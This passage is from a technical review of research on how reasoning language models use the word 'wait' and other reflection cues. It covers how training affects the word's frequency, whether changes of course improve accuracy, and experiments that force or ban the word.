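Fine-tuning on traces has the same effect. Of 14 models that started from a base without "wait" and were then trained on traces, 13 began using it, and the median rate across all 14 was 3.54. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, more often starts sentences with "but" and "perhaps". *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) likewise finds that a model fine-tuned on another model's traces uses hesitation words far more often than a zero-RL model.

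Several developers started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes it possible to compare training methods:

| Model | Training | MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 91.4% | 0.002 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 32B | Zero-RL | 83.8% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on traces | 89.5% | 3.25 |
| QwQ-32B | Initial fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 4.42 |

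Open-Reasoner-Zero writes "wait" about 2,000 times less often than DeepSeek's fine-tuned model but scores slightly higher on MATH-500. Ranking the models by how often they write "wait" would put the most accurate one on this benchmark near the bottom. MATH-500 is easy for models at this level, though, so harder problems might reveal differences that don't show up in these scores.

### Recipes that multiply the word or erase it

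When a model already writes "wait", reinforcement learning can push the rate in either direction. OLMo-3 Think had trained on about 2.3 million traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), and then on preference data, before the reinforcement learning shown here:

| Reinforcement learning applied to | MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
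|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B base | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B base | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 90.0% → 91.0% | 3.86 → 4.52 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B Think | 91.4% → 93.0% | 4.52 → 4.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, after fine-tuning on 512 "wait" traces | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

In the first run, accuracy and the use of "wait" rose together, much as they did in R1-Zero. The model also began to use the word differently. The share of occurrences written with a comma, as in "Wait, is that correct?", fell from 89% to 38%, while the share that were repetitions, such as "Wait, wait", nearly doubled. The average length of sentences beginning with the word fell from 11.8 words to 6.1.

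On one problem that all three solved, the base model used "wait" 10 times in 2,162 tokens, an intermediate checkpoint used it 16 times in 2,022, and the final model used it 36 times in 2,764. The base model used it to question a result. The final model also used it to restate values that were already correct, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

The increase depended on the training recipe. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO and no KL penalty, and the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value. In the developers' run, it had risen to 1.58 times by the same step. With a small KL penalty, the rate hardly changed across all responses (0.97 times) and rose slightly among those that finished within the token limit (1.13 times).

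For the experiment in the last row of the table, the researchers introduced "wait" themselves by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which doesn't normally write the word, on 512 correct traces whose sentences began with "Wait,". They expected reinforcement learning to amplify it. After 400 steps of GRPO, the word did not occur once in more than 3 million tokens, even though accuracy had nearly doubled.

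Responses also shrank from 2,466 to 767 tokens. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses had been hitting the 3,072-token limit and earning no reward, so training may have discouraged long responses and removed "wait" along with them. Kou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and counted "wait" only in responses that finished. Its rate still fell from 7.45 to less than 0.01, and accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%.

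This control makes truncation an unlikely explanation. Kou and colleagues conclude that training penalised the word itself, but "wait" may not have been a special target. When they planted "Next," instead in the run with the shorter limit, GRPO removed 88% of it. The planted "Wait,"s were added as sentence openers, not because a solution had gone wrong, so training may have removed them because they contributed little. The result doesn't show that GRPO would remove a "wait" that a model uses to catch mistakes.

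### Temperature and choice of problems

These rates also depend on the sampling temperature. The rate for OLMo-3's final zero-RL checkpoint was 12.4 at a temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 at 0.6. The higher rate is one "wait" every 13 tokens, which is hard to reconcile with ordinary reasoning.

Some responses were probably stuck in loops. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found that reasoning models often repeat the same text at low temperatures. Kou and colleagues don't test this explanation, but at the lower temperature, 29% of the final checkpoint's responses hit the token limit, compared with 18% of the base model's.

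The sensitivity seems to have developed late in training. At step 400, the rate was 1.58 times the base model's at temperature 1.0 and 1.55 times with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

The size of the increase also depends on the problems. Among finished responses, OLMo-3's zero-RL training raised the rate from 5.03 to 7.37 on AIME 2024 but from 4.62 to 17.10 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. If the model had learned to write "wait" when a problem needed more checking, the larger increase should have been on AIME.

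### The injected-error test

A frequent word can still be informative if it appears more often after errors than after correct steps. To test this, Kou and colleagues took the opening steps of correct solutions and made a copy of each with one arithmetic error. The model continued both versions, and they recorded whether a reflection word appeared within the next two sentences. The hit rate *H* is the share of versions with an error that were followed by the word, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the same share for error-free versions.

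Two standard measures from signal detection theory summarise the rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is zero if the word is equally common with and without an error, and grows as the two rates separate. The criterion, *c*, describes how readily the model writes the word at all, and a lower value means more readily. For "wait" alone, OLMo-3's results were:

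| Checkpoint | After an error | After correct steps | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After zero-RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

The trained model writes "wait" more readily in both conditions, but the increase is much larger after errors. Kou and colleagues had instead expected the word to lose its connection to errors as it became more common. The same pattern appeared when they counted any of their reflection words, with d′ rising from 0.57 to 1.09.

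A "wait" gives some information about whether the step before it is wrong, but not much, because most steps in a solution are correct. If 5% of steps contained an error, about 13% of the steps followed by "wait" would be wrong at the trained model's rates, compared with 11% at the base model's. The absence of the word would be more useful, since only about 1.8% of the trained model's steps without a "wait" after them would be wrong, compared with 3.4% for the base model.

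False alarms rose by about a quarter, while the overall rate of "wait" more than doubled. Part of this difference may come from the method, since the test counts a string of "wait"s once and the word rate counts each one. If so, some of the increase in the word rate would be repetition at places where the model already wrote "wait".

Only zero-RL made models write "wait" more readily. In OLMo-3 Think, which had already been trained on traces, reinforcement learning left sensitivity and criterion almost unchanged at 7 billion parameters, and at 32 billion the criterion shifted slightly towards writing the word less readily. A "wait" therefore may not mean as much at one checkpoint as at another.

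The injected errors were all arithmetic slips, so the test doesn't cover a wrong method or a misread question. It also counts a hit whether or not the model then fixes the error.

### A judge that reversed the trend

Word counts miss reflection that uses other words, and for this reason Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o label behaviours such as verification and backtracking. Kou and colleagues tested two smaller language models as judges of this kind. A panel of ten annotators with PhD-level training agreed on labels for 60 sentences from OLMo-3's base model and a late zero-RL checkpoint, without seeing the judges' answers. The question was whether each sentence revised something earlier in the trace. The researchers then weighted the results to estimate how common revisions were overall:

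| Labelled by | Base model | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The human labels show revisions becoming much more common during training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's labels show them becoming half as common, because it marked revisions in the base model's text where the panel saw none. The human figure for the late checkpoint is imprecise (95% interval 4.4% to 36.0%), but even the lower end is above the base model's 1.3%.

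The usual check on a judge, its overall agreement with human labels, would not have exposed the problem. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.64 for the judge that reversed the trend and 0.71 for the one that matched it. Both figures pool the two checkpoints, so they don't show whether a judge makes most of its mistakes on one of them. Kou and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, so Zeng and colleagues' labels may be sound, but confirming the trends in those labels would require human labels from both early and late in training.

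## Whether changing course in a trace makes the answer more accurate

A model can write "wait" and then carry on as before, so testing whether reconsideration helps requires finding the traces in which the model switches approaches and checking how often they end in a correct answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) did this for more than a million traces. They found that reasoning shifts are rare and usually go with lower accuracy, and they interpret these shifts as symptoms of unstable reasoning, not as a means of self-correction.

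### Detecting a reasoning shift

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on three kinds of task, in separate runs: maths problems, cryptic crossword clues, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. They tested 20 checkpoints from each run on MATH-500, 130 clues and 500 Rush Hour boards, sampling eight responses per question at each of four temperatures. This produced 723,200 traces. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, which they trained only on maths, added another 320,000.

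A trace had to pass two tests to count as containing a shift. A program searched it for a cue from a long list that included "wait", "actually", "instead" and "contradiction". GPT-4o then judged whether the model had materially revised its plan, for example by rejecting a hypothesis or switching methods. Switching from completing the square to factoring while solving a quadratic equation would count, but writing "wait" and continuing with the same method would not. In doubtful cases, the researchers recorded no shift.

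The cue list seems to miss little, since human readers found no shifts in 100 responses without a cue. The judge, GPT-4o, is harder to assess. It matched the majority of the human annotators on 18 of 20 traces, but any two annotators agreed only about 70% of the time, evidently because people differ on what counts as a change of course.

The prompts also encouraged these shifts. The crossword prompt told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, and the maths prompt told it to repeat its steps if it spotted an error. The maths prompt also set a 750-token limit, which left little room to complete a second approach after abandoning the first.

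### Accuracy with and without a shift

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, maths | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also pool the three tasks and report an accuracy of 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without. These figures are misleading because about 83% of the traces with a shift come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solves whether or not it changes course. Without Rush Hour, accuracy is roughly 15% with a shift and 28% without.

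Within maths, some of the accuracy gap comes from difficulty, because the model changes course more often on problems it tends to get wrong. The researchers adjusted for this with problem fixed effects, which in effect compare traces on the same problem. The gap shrank from 18.4 to 8.3 percentage points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 37.9 to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17.6 to 5.3 for Llama. Difficulty explains more than half of the raw gap in all three models, but traces with a shift remain less accurate. Liu and colleagues' results on R1-Zero were less negative, with reflective answers doing no better than others on nearly half the questions.

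The adjustment can't show that shifts cause errors, since a model may change course mainly in attempts that are already failing. Another comparison in the paper fits that explanation. At a temperature of 0.7, maths traces containing any cue from the list were 4.0 points less accurate than the rest, while traces in which GPT-4o also found a change of plan were 13.9 points less accurate. Neither figure is adjusted for difficulty, and this analysis found far fewer shifts than the main one at the same temperature. Still, the comparison suggests that a real change of course is a stronger sign of a wrong answer than the cue words alone.

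The crossword results don't support a conclusion either way. The raw advantage of 10.5 points for traces with a shift drops to 3.3 after adjustment and is no longer statistically significant. The advantage comes from the lower temperatures, and at temperature 0.7, traces with a shift were less accurate. Only about 1,000 crossword traces contained a shift, and many of those are probably near-copies of each other, because at temperature 0 a model gives almost the same response each time. Elsewhere the paper reports the raw gap for the same 83,200 traces as −6.2 points, without explaining the discrepancy.

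### Two shift rates for DeepSeek-R1

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, to see whether larger models behave differently. Their text gives R1's shift rate on MATH-500 as 0.00% to 0.25%, too low for a stable comparison. Their summary of results gives 4.96%, and the appendix lists 188 to 207 shifts among 4,000 traces at each temperature, or 4.7% to 5.2%. The higher rate is probably correct, since the detailed counts support it. In those counts, R1 was right in 17–25% of traces with a shift and 53–56% of those without.

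Both accuracies are oddly low for R1. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured 98.4% on the same benchmark for a later version of the model, which needed 2,241 tokens on average to reach its first answer. If the 750-token limit also applied to R1, many of its traces would have ended before reaching an answer. The judge also read only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, so it would have missed any later shift. These results are therefore weak evidence of how R1 reasons when it has enough tokens.

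### Training and "aha" events

The researchers found no sign that shifts became more common or more useful during training, but training changed the models only slightly. Accuracy on maths rose from 31.0% to 35.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 61.6% to 66.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 40.2% to 48.4% for Llama. Accuracy on crosswords rose from 7.7% to 10.0%, and on Rush Hour it stayed near zero. R1-Zero had improved far more, and a behaviour that emerges over thousands of steps of successful training might not appear in runs of this size.

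The paper also defines an "aha" event, which is stricter than a reasoning shift and applies to a question *q* at a checkpoint *k*. It has three conditions:

- At every earlier checkpoint, accuracy on *q* was below a threshold δ₁.
- At every earlier checkpoint, the share of traces on *q* with a shift was below δ₂.
- At checkpoint *k*, P(correct | shift) − P(correct) is greater than δ₃.

All three thresholds default to 0.125, or one response in eight. With eight responses per question, the first two conditions require that no earlier checkpoint solved the question or changed course on it even once. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also searched over looser thresholds. With the settings they selected, at most 0.57% of question–checkpoint pairs in maths qualified at any temperature.

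Such events are rare partly because the definition excludes every question the model could already solve. A single trace can also satisfy the third condition. In one of the paper's examples, one response out of eight contained a shift, and the checker marked only that response as correct, for a gain of 87.5 points. The answer should be the sum of the absolute values of four integers, but the paper gives the model's answer as −1/27, which can't be right. This aha moment therefore looks like a marking error.

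### The forced second attempt

Since spontaneous shifts didn't seem to help, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro tried triggering reconsideration themselves. After each response, they queried the model again with the same settings and added a cue telling it to reconsider and think step by step. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on maths rose by 8.41 points. The gains were negligible on crosswords (0.45 points) and Rush Hour (0.01 points), and Llama became less accurate on maths. The paper's counts show how often answers changed in each direction:

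| Model, on maths | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B's right answers became wrong at the same rate as its wrong answers became right. Its accuracy still rose because it had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Only Qwen2.5-7B corrected wrong answers at a clearly higher rate than it lost right ones, and the researchers tested it on far fewer pairs of responses.

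The experiment has no control in which the model makes a second attempt without the cue. Drawing another response to the original prompt would give the same accuracy on average, so resampling alone can't explain the 8.41-point gain. But the second attempt also gave the model another 750 tokens, and a different added sentence might have helped as much as an instruction to reconsider. The gain also doesn't show that spontaneous shifts are useful. The researchers triggered reconsideration after every response, whereas the model changes course on its own in only a few percent of traces, partway through, and perhaps mostly when its reasoning is going badly.

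A shift in the first attempt also predicted lower accuracy on the second. For Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.7, second attempts were right 45% of the time if the first had contained a shift and 65% if it hadn't. Much of the low accuracy of attempts with a shift therefore seems to come from the problems on which the model changes course.

According to d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, forced reconsideration helps most when the model is uncertain, measured by how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. On maths, the most uncertain fifth of Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses gained 15.4 points and the rest gained 5.8, but the uncertain group had more room to improve because it started at only 19.7%. When the researchers controlled for the problem and for whether the first attempt was correct, uncertainty was almost unrelated to success on the second attempt. A smaller experiment with three other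 cues found a strong relationship, so it remains unclear whether uncertainty predicts when reconsideration helps.

### What models do after their first answer

Kang and colleagues defined reflection as everything in a trace after the first candidate answer, instead of relying on cue words. A candidate answer is a value that answers the question or is one trivial step away from doing so. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, mark every line that stated one. Human annotators accepted about 94% of the 426 candidates they checked. The researchers applied this method to 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models, on five sets of competition-style maths problems.

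More than 90% of the reflections, each running from one candidate answer to the next, either moved from one correct answer to another or repeated the same wrong answer. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. That figure makes correction look rarer than it is, because most first answers were already right and a trace can contain many confirmations but usually needs only one correction. A comparison of first and final answers is more informative. These are the averages for four of the eight models:

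| Model | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 7,189 | 3,114 |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 9,465 | 6,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 7,918 | 3,305 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 5,061 | 894 |

Across all eight models, reflection after the first answer raised accuracy by between 1.5 and 3.5 points. It added little on AIME 2024, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 53.3% to 52.1%. A small gain can still matter when accuracy is already high. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-0528 rose from 95.2% to 98.4%, which eliminated two thirds of its errors. Some apparent corrections may be extraction mistakes, because a misread first candidate followed by a correctly read final answer looks the same as a correction.

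Kang and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a candidate answer. The model used 30% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. This 3.8-point loss is close to the 3.5 points that reflection had seemed to contribute. Because this experiment changed the traces, it is better evidence that reflection has some value, although the detector may sometimes have stopped the model too early.

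None of this covers reconsideration before the first answer. If a model notices an arithmetic slip, writes "wait", fixes it and then answers correctly, Kang and colleagues count that as a successful first try. Each of the eight models wrote, on average, more than half of its tokens before its first candidate answer, which left ample room for such corrections. Their finding that the first try matters most is therefore compatible with much self-correction within that try.

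### How reflection and accuracy can rise together without self-correction

If reflection rarely changes an answer, why do models trained on traces full of it do better? To investigate, Kang and colleagues selected correct traces in which the right answer came up more than six times. They cut each trace after its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to the sixth, and had the model that wrote the trace finish from there. This produced six training sets of 28 million tokens each. Because traces with more reflection are longer, the set cut at the sixth candidate covered only 3,405 questions, while the set cut at the first covered 6,754.

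They fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. With traces from Qwen3-8B, models trained on the most reflection scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the least. First answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later correction for 0.3. Correction contributed more with traces from DeepSeek-R1, accounting for 1.15 points of a 3.8-point gain, with the other 2.65 coming from first answers. The models trained on Qwen3-8B's most reflective traces also wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per response, but about the same number of tokens before their first answer.

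The same training traces taught these fine-tuned models both to solve problems better and to keep checking afterwards, so reflection, response length and accuracy rise together. Someone comparing the models could wrongly conclude that the extra reflection was correcting mistakes. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective traces show a model several ways of solving each problem. They did not test this explanation, for example by comparing traces that try a new method with traces that only repeat a check.

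Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy on first answers rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3. Training on successful corrections didn't improve correction either. The researchers built five training sets from the same 6,000 problems, in which the share of traces that corrected a wrong answer ranged from 0% to 100%. Models trained on a larger share were no more accurate overall and no more likely to fix a wrong answer at the next candidate answer, which they did about 4–6% of the time.

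Easy questions can also produce a correlation between reflection and accuracy. Qwen3-8B stated 6.9 candidate answers per response on MATH-500 and 4.3 on the harder AIME 2024, while Magistral stated 9.3 and 3.9. The models rechecked most on the problems they were most likely to get right, so pooling the two benchmarks would make rechecking look helpful. The course changes that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro studied in maths were instead more common on harder problems. A count of "wait" includes both rechecks and course changes, so its correlation with accuracy may depend on which is more common.

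Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The First Impression Problem* that a model forms a guess as soon as it reads a question and reflects excessively if its reasoning then leads to a different answer. If so, a wrong guess could set off a long series of checks even when the reasoning is correct.

### Later solutions and "fake" corrections

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) go further than Kang and colleagues. In *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), they claim that the alternative solutions a model tries after its first may do more harm than good. They compared first and later solutions on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Among cases where at least one solution was wrong, the later solutions replaced a right answer with a wrong one 13–21% of the time and a wrong answer with a right one 1–7% of the time. In the remaining cases, both were wrong.

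Jiang and colleagues describe some of these figures as the chance that a wrong first solution stays wrong, but the percentages also include cases in which the first solution was right. A recalculation using only wrong first solutions shows that later solutions corrected 5–8% of them on AIME 2025 and 1–4% on GPQA-Diamond. We can't calculate how often a right first solution was followed by a wrong one, because the data omit the cases where it stayed right.

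Another experiment in the paper casts doubt on the claim that later solutions reduce accuracy. If later solutions determined the final answer, the figures for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 imply that dropping them would raise its accuracy by about 4 points. When Jiang and colleagues dropped them, accuracy rose only from 61.1% to 61.3%. Across seven models and five benchmarks, accuracy never changed by more than 0.2 points, though token use fell sharply. Later solutions thus appear to be mostly wasted effort, not a major source of wrong answers.

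Kang and colleagues had found that the same model lost 3.8 points when they stopped it at its first candidate answer. Jiang and colleagues instead repeatedly asked the model for its current answer in four different ways, with 12 samples each, and stopped it only when the answers agreed, so some of the useful checking may have happened before they stopped it. The precision of their result is also unclear, because they describe running AIME's 30 questions three times for their main results, and three runs cannot produce a score of 61.3%.

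They also tested how stable correct solutions are by cutting Qwen3-8B's correct solutions at various points and having the model finish each one 100 times. Continuations of first solutions ended in a wrong answer 0.69% of the time, compared with 18.2% for later solutions. But the two averages cover different sets of problems, because the model wrote only one solution to some problems. Comparing first and later solutions to the same problems would show how much of the difference comes from the solutions rather than the problems.

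Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts telling the model that it had made an error early in the trace, and classified its reactions. During the first solution, 67.1% of reactions were true corrections and 32.4% were "fake" corrections, in which the model edited the wording but kept reasoning from the same mistake. During later solutions, 64.2% were fake corrections, and in another 31.1% the model didn't correct the error at all. A fake correction can contain the same reflection words as a real one, so the two can't be distinguished by counting those words.

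## Forcing and banning the word "wait"

Adding or banning the word "wait" is a better test of its effect than comparing responses with and without it, because models may write it mainly in attempts that are already failing. If researchers add "Wait" to every response, its presence no longer depends on how well the response was going, so any change in average accuracy is an effect of adding it.

Forcing or banning "wait" also changes how much the model writes. After an added "Wait", the model writes hundreds or thousands more tokens, in which it can finish a calculation, revise its answer or make a mistake. A model that can't write "wait" usually writes less, and it may express the same doubt in other words. Isolating the word's effect requires a comparison in which the model writes a similar amount of text without it. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro's forced second attempt had no such comparison.

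### Budget forcing in s1

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Gemini model. Their model, s1-32B, ends its reasoning with a special marker before it gives the answer. In a technique they call budget forcing, a program blocks that marker and appends "Wait", so the model keeps reasoning. The program can also impose a maximum length by inserting the marker early. In one example, s1-32B counted two r's in "raspberry" and began to end its reasoning. After the program added "Wait", the model reread the question and counted three.

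Budget forcing raised accuracy from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA-Diamond and from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH-500. AIME has only 30 problems, so that gain is two more correct answers. The MATH-500 gain came from the maximum length, which gave 93.0% without any added "Wait". On AIME, the benefit had levelled off by the sixth time the program blocked the marker, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

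For the same model, natural length is a poor guide to the effect of forced length. When Muennighoff and colleagues kept sampling traces for each AIME problem until one stayed under a length limit, accuracy was higher with tighter limits. They suspect that short traces are mostly those in which the model was on the right track from the start. Forcing traces to be longer, however, did not reduce accuracy and may have raised it slightly.

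Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, attributes most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning in such experiments to the limit on maximum length. When the limit is low, the model has to answer too early, which lowers its accuracy. In Wu's tests, appending "Wait" sometimes helped, sometimes hurt and sometimes made no difference. On most problems the model repeated its earlier answer, and on some it went back and forth between answers.

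Muennighoff and colleagues suggested trying budget forcing on a model trained with reinforcement learning. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) did so with Qwen3.5-4B, which they had trained using GRPO with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per response. They removed the end marker and the final answer, appended "Wait", and repeated this up to four times. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the model wrote about 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens. Accuracy did not change on AIME but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 5.0 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

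The model had room to improve on AIME. Before the GRPO training, it had scored about 30 points higher at the same limit, with responses averaging 27,000 tokens instead of 5,000. Adding "Wait" did not restore whatever the longer responses had contributed.

### "Wait", "Hmm" and a learned token

To test whether the choice of word matters, Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the end marker twice and appended different words or nothing at all:

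| Continuation | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Twice, no added word | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Twice, "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Twice, "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Twice, "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

With "Wait", the model solved one more AIME problem than with "Hmm" and the same number on the other benchmarks. When forced to continue without any added word, it solved 14 fewer problems on MATH-500 and 5 fewer on GPQA-Diamond than when it wasn't forced to continue, so some cue seems better than none. But the comparison fixes the number of continuations but not their length, so the cues may have led to different amounts of text.

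*Believe Your Model* (2026) tested four cues on a larger sample, with 64 responses per question from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, inserting them where the model's confidence dropped sharply. Average accuracy across all questions was 67.1% with "wait", 66.9% with "Wait", 66.8% with "Hmm" and 66.9% with "Alternatively". On AIME 2024, the largest gap was between the two spellings of the same word, 82.9% for "wait" and 85.5% for "Wait", which gives an idea of how much such scores vary by chance.

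Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, replaced the word with a new token that has no spelling. A model represents each token internally as a list of numbers. The researchers started from the numbers for "Wait" and adjusted only those, using GRPO on maths questions, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They then forced up to three continuations within 9,216 tokens on three models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Accuracy in per cent, with standard errors, was:

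| Model and benchmark | No forcing | "Alternatively" | "Hmm" | "Wait" | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 78.8 ± 0.3 | 79.5 ± 0.3 | 80.1 ± 0.2 | 83.7 ± 0.4 |
| Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 79.9 ± 0.3 | 80.3 ± 0.4 | 80.8 ± 0.4 | 81.2 ± 0.3 | 82.5 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.9 ± 0.7 | 23.5 ± 0.7 | 24.5 ± 0.6 | 23.9 ± 0.7 | 24.1 ± 0.7 |
| Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 88.8 ± 0.3 | 89.3 ± 0.3 | 91.2 ± 0.3 | 91.7 ± 0.3 | 94.9 ± 0.2 |
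| Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 89.4 ± 0.3 | 89.8 ± 0.3 | 91.7 ± 0.2 | 92.2 ± 0.2 | 92.9 ± 0.2 |
| Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 46.1 ± 0.8 | 46.5 ± 0.7 | 47.2 ± 0.7 | 47.2 ± 0.8 | 46.8 ± 0.8 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 78.4 ± 0.4 | 79.8 ± 0.4 | 85.2 ± 0.2 | 84.9 ± 0.4 | 93.8 ± 0.1 |
| Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 79.6 ± 0.3 | 81.9 ± 0.4 | 86.2 ± 0.3 | 86.0 ± 0.3 | 90.0 ± 0.3 |
| Llama-8B, AIME 2024 | 35.7 ± 0.8 | 36.9 ± 0.8 | 38.2 ± 0.7 | 38.4 ± 0.8 | 41.3 ± 0.9 |

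"Wait" and "Hmm" score within a point of each other in every row, and both score higher than "Alternatively". The learned token did best on the two easier benchmarks, but on AIME it helped only the Llama model. An explicit instruction did not work as well as "Wait" alone. With the instruction "Critique your previous step and try again", the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 76.1% on GSM8K, below its score without forcing.

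Some of these gains depend on how the researchers marked the answers. They used a program to look for a correct answer in the required format, and a second language model to grade responses in which the program found none. With the program alone, the smallest model scored 66.0% on GSM8K without forcing, 62.9% with "Wait" and 80.9% with the learned token. "Wait" therefore appears to reduce accuracy when only the program is used and to raise it when the second model is added. The learned token's large lead with the program alone comes partly from its training, which also rewarded the correct format.

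The learned token also produced longer traces. Ringel and colleagues argue that it improved reasoning as well as adding length, because accuracy was higher with the token among responses of similar length. But the token affects response length, so responses of similar length with and without it may answer quite different problems.

### Repeated extension and the variance explanation

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, made the same three models reason for much longer. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as repeated "Wait"s extended its average trace from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other models and benchmarks. However, these lengths are extreme for GSM8K's grade-school problems, which the model normally finishes in a few hundred tokens.

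Ghosal and colleagues call the early gain an illusion. In their explanation, extra thinking makes the model's answers more varied, and some of the new answers happen to be right. They illustrate this with answers that lie on a line and follow a bell curve with variance σ_a². The reward is another bell curve, centred on the best answer, with variance σ_r². If the two centres are a distance *d* apart, the expected reward is

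E[r] = 1/√(2π(σ_r² + σ_a²)) · exp(−d² / (2(σ_r² + σ_a²)))

More variance spreads the answers towards the best one, which raises the exponential term, but it also spreads them everywhere else, which lowers the fraction in front. The expected reward is highest when the two variances add up to d². For example, with d = 2 and σ_r = 1, the expected reward is 0.072 at σ_a = 0.5, 0.121 at σ_a = 1.73 and 0.072 at σ_a = 5. If the answers already centre on the best one, any extra variance reduces the reward.

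To check this in a real model, the researchers sampled several final answers after each added "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when the answers vary more. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as traces grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points, then rose to 3.0 as accuracy fell below its starting level.

Growing randomness is a plausible explanation for the decline but a weaker one for the early gain. Close answers get no credit, so a wider spread of guesses rarely hits the right number by luck. If a model is already right 82% of the time, changing its answers at random should mostly spoil correct ones. The gain requires changes that fall mainly on wrong answers, and Ringel and colleagues' data for the learned token show this pattern. On GSM8K, 7% of the smallest model's responses went from wrong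 to right, about a third of its wrong answers, while 2% went from right to wrong, less than 3% of its right answers.

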